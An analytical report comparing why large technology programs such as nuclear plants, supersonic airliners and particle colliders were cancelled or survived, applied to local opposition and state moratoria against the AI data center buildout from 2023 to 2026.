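A plant can become very hard to finish even if nobody dismantles it, as happened at Lungmen. Its construction license expired in late 2020, and Taipower dismissed the team in charge of building it, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Warranties lapsed, and suppliers stopped making some of the equipment. In 2018 the legislature had told Taipower to return the plant's 1,744 unused fuel assemblies to the supplier to recover some of their cost. In terms of the continuation rule, an owner who collects the salvage value S also raises C, the cost of completing the plant later. Taiwan has collected little so far. It pays up to NT$200 million a year to store the fuel in the United States, while new fuel for Maanshan, which has a different type of reactor, would cost NT$8 billion, the Taipei Times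 (2026) reported.

For a plant in good condition, the slowest steps are ordering fuel, rebuilding the workforce and renewing the license. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Domino Theory (*Maanshan nuclear power plant could be restarted two times faster*) that each could take two years or less and that they could proceed at the same time. Jan Haverkamp of Greenpeace expected a restart to take about five years, partly because Taiwan had decided after the Fukushima accident that some recommended safety improvements were not worth the money when the licenses would expire within a decade. Expecting a plant to close can therefore make the closure harder to reverse, years before it happens. Germany's last reactors had a similar problem with fuel in 2022.

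The effects of a veto can also outlast the policy it supported. For years the local government in New Taipei City blocked a storage facility for Kuosheng's used fuel. The plant's storage pools filled up, so one reactor had to close ahead of schedule in 2021. Taipower cannot carry out the inspections needed for a restart until the storage facility is operating, because it has nowhere else to put the fuel still inside the reactors.

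The loss of people and suppliers matters even more for new plants. Nuclear Engineering International reports that after decades of little construction, Sweden and the Netherlands need to rebuild skills from welding to project management. South Korea avoided this problem because its companies never stopped building reactors, at home and in the United Arab Emirates. The engineers, contractors and local residents who had defended Shin-Kori 5 and 6 also remained.

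A phase-out can build political support if people come to earn their living from whatever replaces nuclear power. The Korean journalist who was disappointed by the panel's decision concluded that only a broad network of people with jobs and investments in renewable energy could make the phase-out irreversible. Moon's government kept the nuclear industry working when no such network yet existed, and his own party abandoned the policy less than nine years later.

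## What separates the cancelled programs from the survivors

In 2017 South Korea chose to keep building two reactors that still needed nine tenths of their physical construction. Three years earlier Taiwan had given up the Lungmen plant with its first reactor almost finished. Judged by past spending or by the cost to complete, Lungmen was more likely to survive than the Korean reactors. Several other cases are just as surprising, so it makes sense to compare all the cases on the same conditions.

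The table covers seven cancelled programs and seven survivors at the time of the main decision about each. The cost still to come is high if it was more than half of the total, and low if it was less than a tenth. Opposition is broad if it included many people or parties that had earlier backed or accepted the program, and partial if it was large but most supporters kept backing it. The focusing event is a serious accident with the same technology in the previous five years. A new government is one from a different party or coalition that took office in the previous two years. A plant that had never run counts as having a substitute because its region already had electricity without it.

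| Program | Cost still to come | Who would bear the loss | Yearly funding vote | Veto point open to opponents | Opposition | Focusing event | New government | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancelled** | | | | | | | | |
| American SST, 1971 | High | Taxpayers | Yes | Either chamber of Congress | Broad | No | No | Subsonic jets |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Low | Taxpayers | No | Referendum | Broad | No | No | Existing supply |
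| Italy, 1987–90 | Medium | Customers | No | Coalition partner | Broad | Yes | No | Fossil fuels |
| Shoreham, 1989 | Low | Mostly customers | No | County, then state | Broad | Yes | No | Existing supply |
| Super Collider, 1993 | High | Taxpayers | Yes | House | Broad | No | Yes | European collider |
| Germany, 2000–23 | Low | Mostly owners | No | Coalition partner, states | Broad | In 2011 | In 2000 | Coal, then renewables |
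| Lungmen, 2014 | Medium | State utility | Unclear | Cabinet, later voters | Broad | Yes | No | Existing supply |
| **Survived** | | | | | | | | |
| Concorde, 1964 | High | Taxpayers | No, in effect | None | Ministers | No | Yes | Subsonic jets |
| Sweden, 1980 | Medium | State and owners | No | Referendum | Partial | Yes | Yes | None for six working reactors |
| Seabrook, 1990 | Low | Owners and customers | No | Massachusetts, until 1988 | Partial | Yes | No | Existing supply |
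| Space station, 1993 | High | Taxpayers | Yes | House | Broad | No | Yes | None |
| Large Hadron Collider, 1996 | High | Member states | No | None | Narrow | No | – | None |
| Britain's reactors, 2011 | High | Customers and taxpayers | No | Few | Narrow | Yes | Yes | Gas and wind |
| Shin-Kori 5 and 6, 2017 | High | State utility | No | Citizens' panel | Partial | No | Yes | Existing supply |

### Conditions found on both sides

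Five of the seven survivors still had more than half of their cost ahead of them, compared with only two of the cancelled programs. But whether a program still needs somebody's consent seems to matter more than how far it has advanced. Nuclear plants need their last approvals just before they start, so opponents of Zwentendorf and Shoreham had their best chance when the owners had already spent almost all the money. The American airliner and the collider needed new money from Congress every year and faced their opponents earlier.

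A yearly vote gives opponents repeated chances to cancel a program, but programs can survive it. In 1991 the House debated the collider and the space station within eight days of each other and kept both, as the journalist Mervis reported. Two years later it voted to end the collider and keep the station.

Who stood to bear the loss also does little to separate the cancelled programs from the survivors. Taxpayers or electricity customers stood to bear most of it in six of the seven cancelled programs, which made cancellation easier to finance, but the same was true of Concorde, the space station and Shin-Kori. France's claim as a partner mattered for Concorde. The agreement reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* divided the work, spending and proceeds equally, so a British withdrawal would have left France with Britain's half of the bill.

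Cost overruns alone don't separate the cancelled programs from the survivors. Three of the cancelled programs had them, but so did the survivors. A secret brief to the British prime minister in June 1964, published by the National Archives, put Concorde's cost at nearly that of two Channel Tunnels and called it "unwelcome and uneconomic" for the state airline that would have to fly it. By 1993, NASA had spent $9 billion on the space station, more than it had once expected the whole program to cost, according to *International Space Station narrowly avoids cancellation*. That February, when the Clinton administration promised to cancel neither the station nor the collider, the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station, Collider Spared, but Cuts Loom* (1993) put the station's total cost at $30 billion and the collider's at $8.2 billion. If Congress had simply wanted the larger saving, it would have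 cancelled the station instead of the collider.

Foreign rivalry also helped to start these programs but didn't determine which side would finish. Kennedy announced the American airliner because of Concorde, and physicists wanted the American collider to outdo CERN's. Rivalry becomes a weaker argument when the rival does badly, and Nixon's reviewers judged Concorde too noisy and expensive to be a threat. Britain and France continued with Concorde after the United States cancelled its airliner in 1971.

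Five of the seven survivors faced a new government, compared with two of the cancelled programs. This is surprising, because experiments on escalation suggest that people who inherit a project find it easier to stop. Harold Wilson, Thorbjörn Fälldin and Moon Jae-in all took office wanting to stop a program and failed. Wilson's ministers wanted to cut expensive prestige projects because they had inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit, according to *A Treaty too Far?*, but the Concorde treaty stopped them from cancelling the plane. Cabinet papers described by Kossoff (1999), in *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, show that they still wanted to be rid of it in 1968.

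A much larger study, *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), points the other way. It tracked the federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress was most likely to end, cut or restructure a program when its party makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the program. The two results can be reconciled. Most federal programs have no treaty behind them and no half-built tunnel, so a new majority that dislikes one can end it fairly quietly. A new government may be just as eager to end a large construction program, but it faces contractors, partners and workers who have something to lose. The Democrats also controlled both chambers when the supersonic transport began and when it ended, and the House throughout the collider's life, so a change of majority explains neither vote.

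### Supporters who changed sides

A veto point, meaning a body that can block a program, seems nearly necessary for cancellation but far from sufficient. All seven cancelled programs had a veto point that opponents could use, and all seven had a substitute. Four of the survivors also had a veto point and four had a substitute, so a program can have either and still survive. Concorde had no veto point, so even a cabinet that disliked it could not find a cheap way to cancel it.

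The cancelled programs differed from the survivors most clearly in who opposed them. Each cancelled program lost people who had once supported or at least accepted it: senators who had always voted for the supersonic transport, the Austrian People's Party, the Italian Socialists, and in Germany first the Social Democrats and then the Christian Democrats. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang halted the Lungmen plant after having built the country's other nuclear plants. In Sweden, by contrast, the three parties that favored nuclear power stayed united. New Hampshire's government kept supporting Seabrook, and both of Britain's main parties continued to back new reactors.

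Research on nuclear power in Europe reached a similar conclusion. *The politics of nuclear energy in Western Europe*, a volume edited by Müller and Thurner, covers 16 countries over more than 60 years. *Understanding Policy Reversals and Policy Stability* (Müller and Thurner, 2017) lists possible causes, which include protest movements, public opinion, accidents, the openness of electoral and federal systems, and the parties' pursuit of votes, office or principle. It also lists path dependence, the idea that a country's existing investment in nuclear power makes it more likely to continue.

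Müller, Thurner and Schulze, in *Conclusion*, checked these ideas with seven detailed country studies, shorter accounts of the other West European countries, and a statistical analysis. They argued that mainstream parties had come to compete over nuclear power and changed position very readily when government office was at stake. They rejected the views that experts had decided nuclear policy and that the conflict set established parties and business against protesters and Greens. The project's summary, MZES's *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, adds that public opinion was an important influence, but that politicians kept considerable freedom in the critical decisions.

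This fits Austria and Italy well, where a large party turned against a nuclear plant partly to embarrass or pressure its rivals. It also helps explain why referendums can have opposite effects. Austria's became a vote on Kreisky, whereas Sweden's parties designed their referendum to keep nuclear power out of an election.

The finding applies less well to Congress, where members vote more independently of their parties. The space station survived a House vote in June 1993 by one vote, with 104 Democrats and 112 Republicans in favor and 153 Democrats, 61 Republicans and an independent opposed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Neither party was competing for office by defending or attacking the station. The Los Angeles Times' *Local and Global Reasons to Fund a Space Station* reported that a majority of the 114 new House members voted to end both the station and the collider, so the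 newcomers cannot explain why only the collider was cancelled.

Jobs are the usual explanation for that difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *House Votes Down Super Collider, but Senate Could Still Save It* (1993) put the station's employment at 17,000 and the collider's at 7,000. It also credited the glamour of space and intense lobbying, including Boeing television commercials that recalled the race to the moon. But a third of California's representatives voted to kill the station, even though their state stood to gain 4,300 jobs and billions of dollars in contracts from it, more than any other state. Jobs probably made enough difference to decide a one-vote result, but they didn't guarantee any particular member's support.

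The condition that former supporters opposed the program is partly circular. A program that has won every previous vote can lose the next one only if supporters switch sides, don't vote or lose their seats, so saying that former supporters opposed the airliner and the collider is close to saying that Congress ended them. The condition is more informative in Austria and Italy, where the parties changed position before the decision. In every case, it is harder to explain why the former supporters changed position.

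### Why one accident had opposite effects

Recent accidents do not reliably separate the cancelled programs from the survivors. Four of the cancelled programs had one, but so did three of the survivors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that countries also responded differently to Fukushima. Some began or accelerated a phase-out, some reduced their reliance on nuclear power, and others continued or expanded its use.

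In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) examined why policy responses to the accident differed across 12 established democracies. They used news agency reports, opinion surveys, parliamentary records, legislation and newspaper editorials from the two years after it. Their results suggest that an accident is more likely to change policy when intense protest agrees with general public opinion and has major political allies. They also suggest that intense protest is more likely when opponents can draw on an existing debate and existing organizations. Germany met all of these conditions in 2011. Bernardi and colleagues offer these findings as hypotheses for later research, so the German case illustrates them but can't confirm them.

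In *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues asked a similar question about France, Britain, Germany and Italy. They gathered 266 documents, including scholarly articles, official pages, reports and news stories, sorted their contents under 60 codes, and refined the results in two workshops with 12 and 18 nuclear experts. The 21 factors they found that help a national nuclear industry withstand shocks include skilled workers, public money, friendly media, a plan for waste and local support. Together the factors make up what the historian Thomas Hughes called momentum, the resistance to change that a technology acquires as companies, agencies and schools grow up around it.

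Researchers who compared the French and Italian nuclear programs concluded that an accident matters less than the state of the industry when it happens. Italy's program never got beyond its growth phase and peaked at 4.6 percent of the country's electricity, while France had a state-owned utility, standard reactor designs and a central government committed to both. After Chernobyl, French officials blamed the accident on Soviet mismanagement and said it could not happen in France. The state of the industry also mattered in the 1973 oil crisis, which should have helped nuclear power. Oil dependence was 69 percent in France and 75 percent in Italy, but only France responded by rapidly expanding its nuclear program.

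The study is persuasive about Italy and France, but less so about Germany. It attributes the German and Italian exits partly to elements of direct democracy, which exposed nuclear policy to public fear. But Germany never held a national referendum on nuclear power, and as Kirchhof points out, its parliament made the decision. Dei and colleagues also count local vetoes as an element of direct democracy, so the German states' powers over nuclear plants are a better example.

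A larger difficulty is that the study compares only four countries on 21 factors, so many different combinations of factors would fit the four outcomes equally well. The study also draws on documents written by people who mostly knew how each program had turned out. "Political support", one of the factors it emphasizes most, is hard to separate from the outcome, because a country whose politicians have just decided to close its reactors will score badly on it. Dei and colleagues acknowledge that Austria's 1978 vote, which lay outside their comparison, shows that a program can collapse without any outside shock.

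### How far the technology had failed

Technical failures gave opponents of the supersonic transport a strong case, but politics determined whether that case succeeded. Of the cancelled programs, this is the one that was most plausibly failing already when politicians ended it. Its wing design, sonic boom and commercial prospects had all disappointed by 1969, yet Nixon and the Senate both continued it that year. Concorde shared its worst defects and carried passengers until 2003.

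Cohen and Noll (1983) studied this delay between failure and cancellation in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology*. They assumed that politicians rationally pursue their own political interests and worked out how such politicians would treat a program to commercialize a new technology. Such a program is not an especially attractive way to distribute benefits at first, but once it is under way, politicians have reasons to rush through the research and start on a large demonstration. They also have reasons to continue when they know the payoff will not justify the cost, and to change the program's goals so that commercial success matters less. These predictions seemed to fit both the space shuttle and the Clinch River breeder reactor, a demonstration plant planned for Tennessee.

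*The Technology Pork Barrel*, by Cohen, Noll and Banks, extended the work to six American programs, adding the supersonic transport, communications satellites, solar cells and synthetic fuels. In an interview with Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Cohen said that only the satellites had been worth their cost, although she also considered solar cells a technical success. She called the other four programs failures because the government didn't change course when it learned they probably wouldn't work. Her standard is sensible for research, where a disappointing result can still be worth paying for.

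The case for the Clinch River breeder reactor rested on 1960s forecasts of fast growth in electricity demand, a shortage of uranium and a boom in ordinary reactors. Cohen said all three had proved wrong by 1975, but the government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years. As its estimated cost rose, officials cut breeder research that might have been useful later. Cohen attributed the plant's survival to subcontracts spread around the country. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center adds that the Atomic Energy Commission needed a new project to justify its budget, and that Nixon valued the plant more for its jobs and votes than for its commercial prospects.

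So work on a failing technology can continue for years if it has enough supporters. Failure doesn't reliably lead to cancellation either. Of Cohen's four failures, Congress stopped the airliner in 1971 and Clinch River in 1983, but the shuttle flew until 2011.

The other cancelled programs had fewer technical problems. The geological fault under Lungmen may have been a good technical reason to abandon it, but Taiwan never settled the question. Shoreham's reactor ran at low power, but cost and the dispute over evacuation ruined the plant. The collider's magnets had passed their first major test. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reports that *Science* asked House members who had turned against the collider since 1992 why they had done so. Most called the vote a necessary attack on the deficit and said they still approved of the project. Politicians have reasons to be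 kind about a project they have just voted to end, but these answers agree with the physicists' view that it would have worked. Zwentendorf never started up, so it has no operating record. Italy's Caorso had worked, and Germany's reactors were among the best performers in the world.

Technical failure was therefore a major cause of one of the seven endings and a possible cause of another. Economic weakness was more common. A program can work as its engineers promised and still be a poor use of money, because demand grows slowly or something cheaper appears. The continuation rule applies in the same way whether a machine breaks or nobody needs it.

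### What fourteen cases can establish

Every cancelled program in the table had a veto point open to its opponents. But the table includes programs because of how they ended, so even careful scoring can't show how likely a program with a veto point is to be cancelled. The table would look the same if 70 large programs had faced one and one in ten was cancelled, or if 7,000 had and only one in a thousand was.

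The table includes Seabrook because it resembled Shoreham, and the Large Hadron Collider because it resembled the cancelled American collider. Anything both programs in a pair share, such as a cost overrun, will therefore seem to have no effect on whether a program is cancelled. In a random sample of large programs, those with the worst overruns might well be cancelled more often.

The choice of cases also favors political explanations. While Shoreham was under construction, American utilities cancelled more than 100 other nuclear plants, many because demand for electricity had slowed and building costs had soared. Few of those cancellations needed a referendum or a vote in Congress. Including those plants in the table would make economics look far more important. They are missing because they attracted less attention than Shoreham, a finished plant that the state bought for $1.

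With so few programs, chance can produce a pattern. If someone picked seven of the fourteen at random and called them "cancelled", all seven would have a veto point about one time in ten, and the same is true of substitutes. With eight conditions in the table, one such result would not be surprising. Chance is a less likely explanation for broad opposition, which appears in all the cancelled programs and only one survivor. That would happen by chance about once in 400 tries. But broad opposition is also the score that depends most on judgment, and the scorer knows how each case ended.

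Other scores are open to dispute. The table records no new government in Italy because the same parties stayed in power, but Franchino, a political scientist, lists changes in government among the forces that shaped Italian nuclear policy. Germany could count as two cases, one in 2000 and one in 2011, with different answers in two columns. The cases also influenced one another, so they prove less than independent cases would. Kirchhof writes that Austria's referendum inspired Sweden's, and the collider and the space station competed for money in the same Congress.

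Berry and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following each program from its creation, regardless of outcome. They found that programs were often ended or restructured, contrary to the prevailing view that federal programs never end. This is the best available evidence against assuming that a program will survive because most seem to. But their method gives a small grant program the same weight as a particle accelerator, and no comparable count exists for programs that had already spent billions on construction.

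## The AI buildout and the resistance to it, 2023–2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for a large part of the AI buildout, and other developers build data centers to rent out. Because there is no single budget that a legislature could refuse to renew, opponents can't end the buildout with one vote, the way the House ended the Super Collider. But every site needs its own land, permits and electricity, so they can try to stop each project where it needs approval. They succeeded much more often in 2026 than in earlier years, yet the four companies still spent about twice as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

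### What the companies have spent

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment) at over $210 billion between July and September 2026 and over $515 billion since January. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the whole year, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes as nearly three times the level of two years ago. The third-quarter figure was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies spending of about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025, or roughly $450 billion a year.

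| $ billion | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Spent July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | about 45 |
| **Total** | **over 640** | **720–740** | **over 210** |

Not all of this is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending went to its cloud computing division. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, but that money is not yet sunk.

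Announced projects are an even less reliable guide to what companies have spent. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported that Texas had 335 data centers in operation and at least 248 more in planning. But the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking more than 1,800 requests for large new grid connections, mostly from data centers. The requests totaled 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Most of these projects will probably never exist. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, expects developers to complete only about a tenth of the American projects now under way, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*.

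### Borrowing, contracts and chips

So far the four companies together have brought in enough cash to cover their capital spending. Their combined free cash flow, the cash their operations bring in minus their capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, so these three had to draw on savings or raise money, for example by borrowing.

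Some of the borrowing happens outside the companies' own accounts. Two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Meta will pay a fifth of that, and other investors have to supply the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. If it no longer wanted them, it would still have to deal with those investors, much as LILCO had to deal with its creditors.

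Companies have also signed contracts that commit them to future spending. At the end of September, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. Together, these are more than five times what it expects to invest in 2026. They are firmer than an announcement, but they are not sunk costs, because Google has not yet spent the money. A company that cancelled such contracts might owe its suppliers compensation, a termination cost that would depend on the terms of each contract.

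Much of what the companies buy will not last long. Google said that about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If a company invested $100 in these proportions and wrote off the equipment evenly over six years and the buildings evenly over 20, the investment would be worth about $62 on its books after three years and $25 after six.

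These useful lives are accounting estimates. Chips may run for longer, or newer ones may make them uncompetitive sooner. But nuclear plants last much longer, and even the German agreement of 2000 allowed reactors about 32 years. A reactor's owner has paid most of its lifetime cost by the time it is finished, while a data center's owner still has large costs ahead because most of the equipment must be replaced within a decade.

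If the other three companies divided their spending as Google did, about $335 billion of the $515 billion would have gone to equipment with a life of around six years. The true figure is probably lower because Amazon's spending also includes warehouses.

### What the public pays

Governments in the United States have supported data centers largely by giving up tax revenue. In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed a law exempting large data center projects from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). If servers qualify, an owner who replaced them every six years could buy at least three generations of them under the exemption. Texas cities and counties also forgo $1 billion in local taxes in exchange for "minimal job guarantees", according to a headline in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming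 environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

A tax exemption continues until a legislature repeals it, whereas the supersonic transport and the Super Collider needed new money from Congress every year. Exemptions are therefore harder to end through inaction. They are also harder to see, but people had noticed them by 2026. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, reports that Arizona, Illinois and Ohio had frozen their tax incentives.

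Electricity customers may pay more than taxpayers. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites projections that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the proposed sites companies will build. In a Politico poll cited by Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), the prospect of an extra $10 on monthly energy bills halved support for a new local data center.

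In January 2026 President Trump, who supports the buildout, wrote that he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centers. The next day, Microsoft announced a plan to limit the local effects of its sites. Several states have since passed laws to protect customers from these costs. If such laws work, companies will pay the costs instead of the public, which may weaken one of the main reasons for opposing the sites.

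### Counting the projects that opponents stopped

Several organizations count American projects that run into local opposition. Heatmap, a publication on climate and energy, counts only projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, including 21 in the second half of 2025. Data Center Watch, a research firm, also counts delayed projects. Relae counts projects stopped by community pushback, whether a local government refused them or the developer withdrew (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

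| Source of the count | Period | Projects | What happened to them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | at least 25 | Cancelled | at least 4.7 gigawatts |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | at least 75 | Delayed or cancelled | over $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | Stopped: 7 formal denials, 4 zoning bans, 5 withdrawals | $64 billion |

The rise is fairly certain because it appears within each series. Relae counted 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Data Center Watch found about as much opposition in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025, and the number of opposition groups it tracked rose from 396 to 833 in those three months. Some increase was likely anyway, since developers were proposing more data centers. But Heatmap's count of cancellations quadrupled in a year when data centers' electricity use grew by about 22 percent.

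The dollar totals can't be added together, because a project that Data Center Watch recorded as delayed in March could appear again in Relae's figures if a council rejected it in August. A total that combines delays and refusals also counts a delay of a few months the same as a permanent refusal. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, a short summary of a Guardian opinion piece, reports Data Center Watch's count for the first half of 2026 as at least 120 projects. That count includes the first quarter, so adding it to the 75 would count those projects twice.

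McGuireWoods wrote in August that local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Relae's total is also $64 billion, but it must be a different estimate because the quarter it covers had not ended by then. Readers could easily mistake the two figures for the same estimate, or add them and get $128 billion.

More importantly, these totals measure what developers said they would spend, not what anyone lost. They also can't show how much less will be built, since a developer refused in one county may build in another.

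The reason a project stopped is often unclear. Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250-megawatt site in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but the company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) reported that hundreds of residents attended a meeting about a $2 billion data center in Tonawanda, New York, but that the application was on hold because of a backlog at the state's grid operator. Opponents might claim either case as a success.

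Other projects stop because they lack customers. Crusoe, a developer, paused a data center in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google, according to *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026). Counts of projects stopped by local opposition should exclude such cases.

Opposition had stopped only a small part of the buildout by the end of 2025. Heatmap counted 770 planned projects, of which residents or activists were contesting at least 99. It estimates that about 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. If that rate held for all 99, about 40 would be cancelled, or 5 percent of all planned projects. If Freed is right that most projects will fail anyway, some of those 40 would not have been built even without protests. The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 equal about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American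 data centers to need in 2035.

### Most cancelled sites were still plans

The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reviewed the first six weeks of 2026 and found four American projects that developers had cancelled and four more that were unlikely to go ahead. Public opposition played a key role in each. In every case it described, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. It wrote that such cancellations typically happen while developers are buying land or seeking zoning and planning approval.

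The early cancellations are therefore weak evidence about whether heavy spending protects a project. Under the continuation rule, a developer that has not built anything still has almost the whole cost to complete ahead of it. It can also sell the land or look for a more welcoming town. Cloverleaf gave up a site in Greenleaf, Wisconsin, after residents and officials declared their opposition. In San Marcos, Texas, the city council rejected a $1.5 billion campus for the second time, although the city's planning commission had recommended approval. These cases are much closer to Wyhl, where protests stopped a German reactor before construction, than to Zwentendorf, where Austrians voted against opening a finished plant.

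The order of approvals explains part of the difference. Suffolk County could still hold up Shoreham after LILCO had spent billions, but a data center usually needs a zoning decision before the heavy spending begins. Opponents who win at that stage don't have to justify abandoning a finished building.

The largest withdrawal, in Prince William County, Virginia, also came before construction. The Digital Gateway project would have been the largest data center campus in the world, with 37 buildings and 22 million square feet of floor space. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported its end in *全球最大数据中心建设，终止了* (2026). The site lay next to a Civil War battlefield, on land where the county had restricted development. Residents fought the plan for five years, and their lawsuits held it up for much of that time.

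Their decisive argument was that the county had left too little time between the two newspaper notices required before its hearing on rezoning the land. The notices had to be at least six days apart. In March 2026 a Virginia court upheld an earlier ruling that this error made the rezoning invalid. Compass, one of the two developers, withdrew in May. The other, QTS, which is owned by the investment company Blackstone, had expected to share the cost of water, power and other services with Compass. It decided that continuing alone was not worth the higher cost, and withdrew on July 2.

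The two companies had presumably spent a good deal on planning and lawyers, but little compared with the cost of 37 data centers. There is still no clear example of an owner abandoning a large AI site after heavy spending on construction. Such a case would be a better test of whether local opposition can stop a project despite the money already spent. The cancellations so far mainly show that opponents can keep companies from starting construction.

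### Local and state moratoria

Unlike a refusal, which stops one project, a moratorium temporarily stops all new projects in an area. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Most of these measures were meant to give officials time to write development standards, and few were outright bans. Aton points out that local politics is harder for large companies to manage because they have to lobby hundreds of governments and follow different rules in each.

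Some pauses have become permanent bans. In February the city council of Monterey Park, California, adopted a 45-day moratorium while it considered a ban. Five residents had started the campaign, and thousands eventually supported it. When the city put a permanent ban to a vote, 88 percent of voters approved it.

State legislatures moved more slowly. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June 2026. One proposal in Virginia covered data centers as small as 1 megawatt, while several others applied only to those of 100 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it covered a project already in progress at a former mill in the town of Jay. Past investment gave that project political protection. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and said she would have signed the bill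 if it had exempted the project.

New York's legislature passed a bill on June 4 to pause the siting, construction or opening of data centers for one year, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Its sponsors had proposed three years. The bill also ordered a study of data centers' effects on electricity, water and household bills, due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law. The pause would have ended at least six months before the study meant to inform the rules was due.

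In July New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large type that AI companies use. Its scope is still in dispute. Stream Data Centers' proposal for a 500-megawatt site in the town of Alabama, near the historic homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, was still active in December. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* calls it a test of whether the state's restrictions can affect projects already in local permitting. If they can't, the moratorium mainly protects the developers who applied first.

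Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, banned projects involving state land and then asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes the result as a de facto moratorium. A governor can take administrative steps like these without waiting for the legislature, but a later governor can usually undo them just as easily.

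Pennsylvania did not impose a moratorium, but it made local government consent a condition of state permits, according to McGuireWoods, and required developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure. These requirements could outlast a one-year pause. State law now gives Pennsylvania's municipalities a veto, whereas Suffolk County had to create its own over Shoreham by refusing to plan an evacuation.

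### The two halts in Texas

Texas went from promoting data centers to halting them and back again within about a year. In November 2025 Abbott joined Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment and called the state the "epicenter of AI development". Heatmap's review of 2025 found no Texas project that local opposition had stopped. But rural communities, many of them Republican, were becoming angry about data centers' demands on water and the grid, and Abbott was up for reelection in November 2026.

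In June 2026 Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they needed. At a campaign stop in Bullard on June 30, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to "the tax break they are getting", which he had signed into law.

Accounts differ on when the moratorium began because Abbott ordered two. He ordered the first on August 3, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). He told ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit the data centers seeking a grid connection and to let none proceed until the audit was complete. Developers had to disclose their tax incentives, power and water use, owners, and efforts to limit noise and other effects on neighbors. Abbott justified the audit by pointing out that some data centers had ignored an earlier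 state survey of their water and power use.

The order was narrower in practice than it sounded. The state soon planned to audit at most 300 projects, several of which ERCOT had already intended to examine (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The number of projects later grew to 465. ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*), which would put the results after the election.

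A halt on grid connections also left a gap, because a developer with its own power plant might not need a connection. In a second order, on September 21, Abbott directed the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing data center projects permits for air pollution and for stormwater on construction sites. This order also applied in parts of the state outside ERCOT's grid. According to the Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), Abbott said data centers had to complete the audits by ERCOT and the state's water agency, and "until they do, TCEQ will issue no permits". Hawking's *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (2026) dates the moratorium from this second order.

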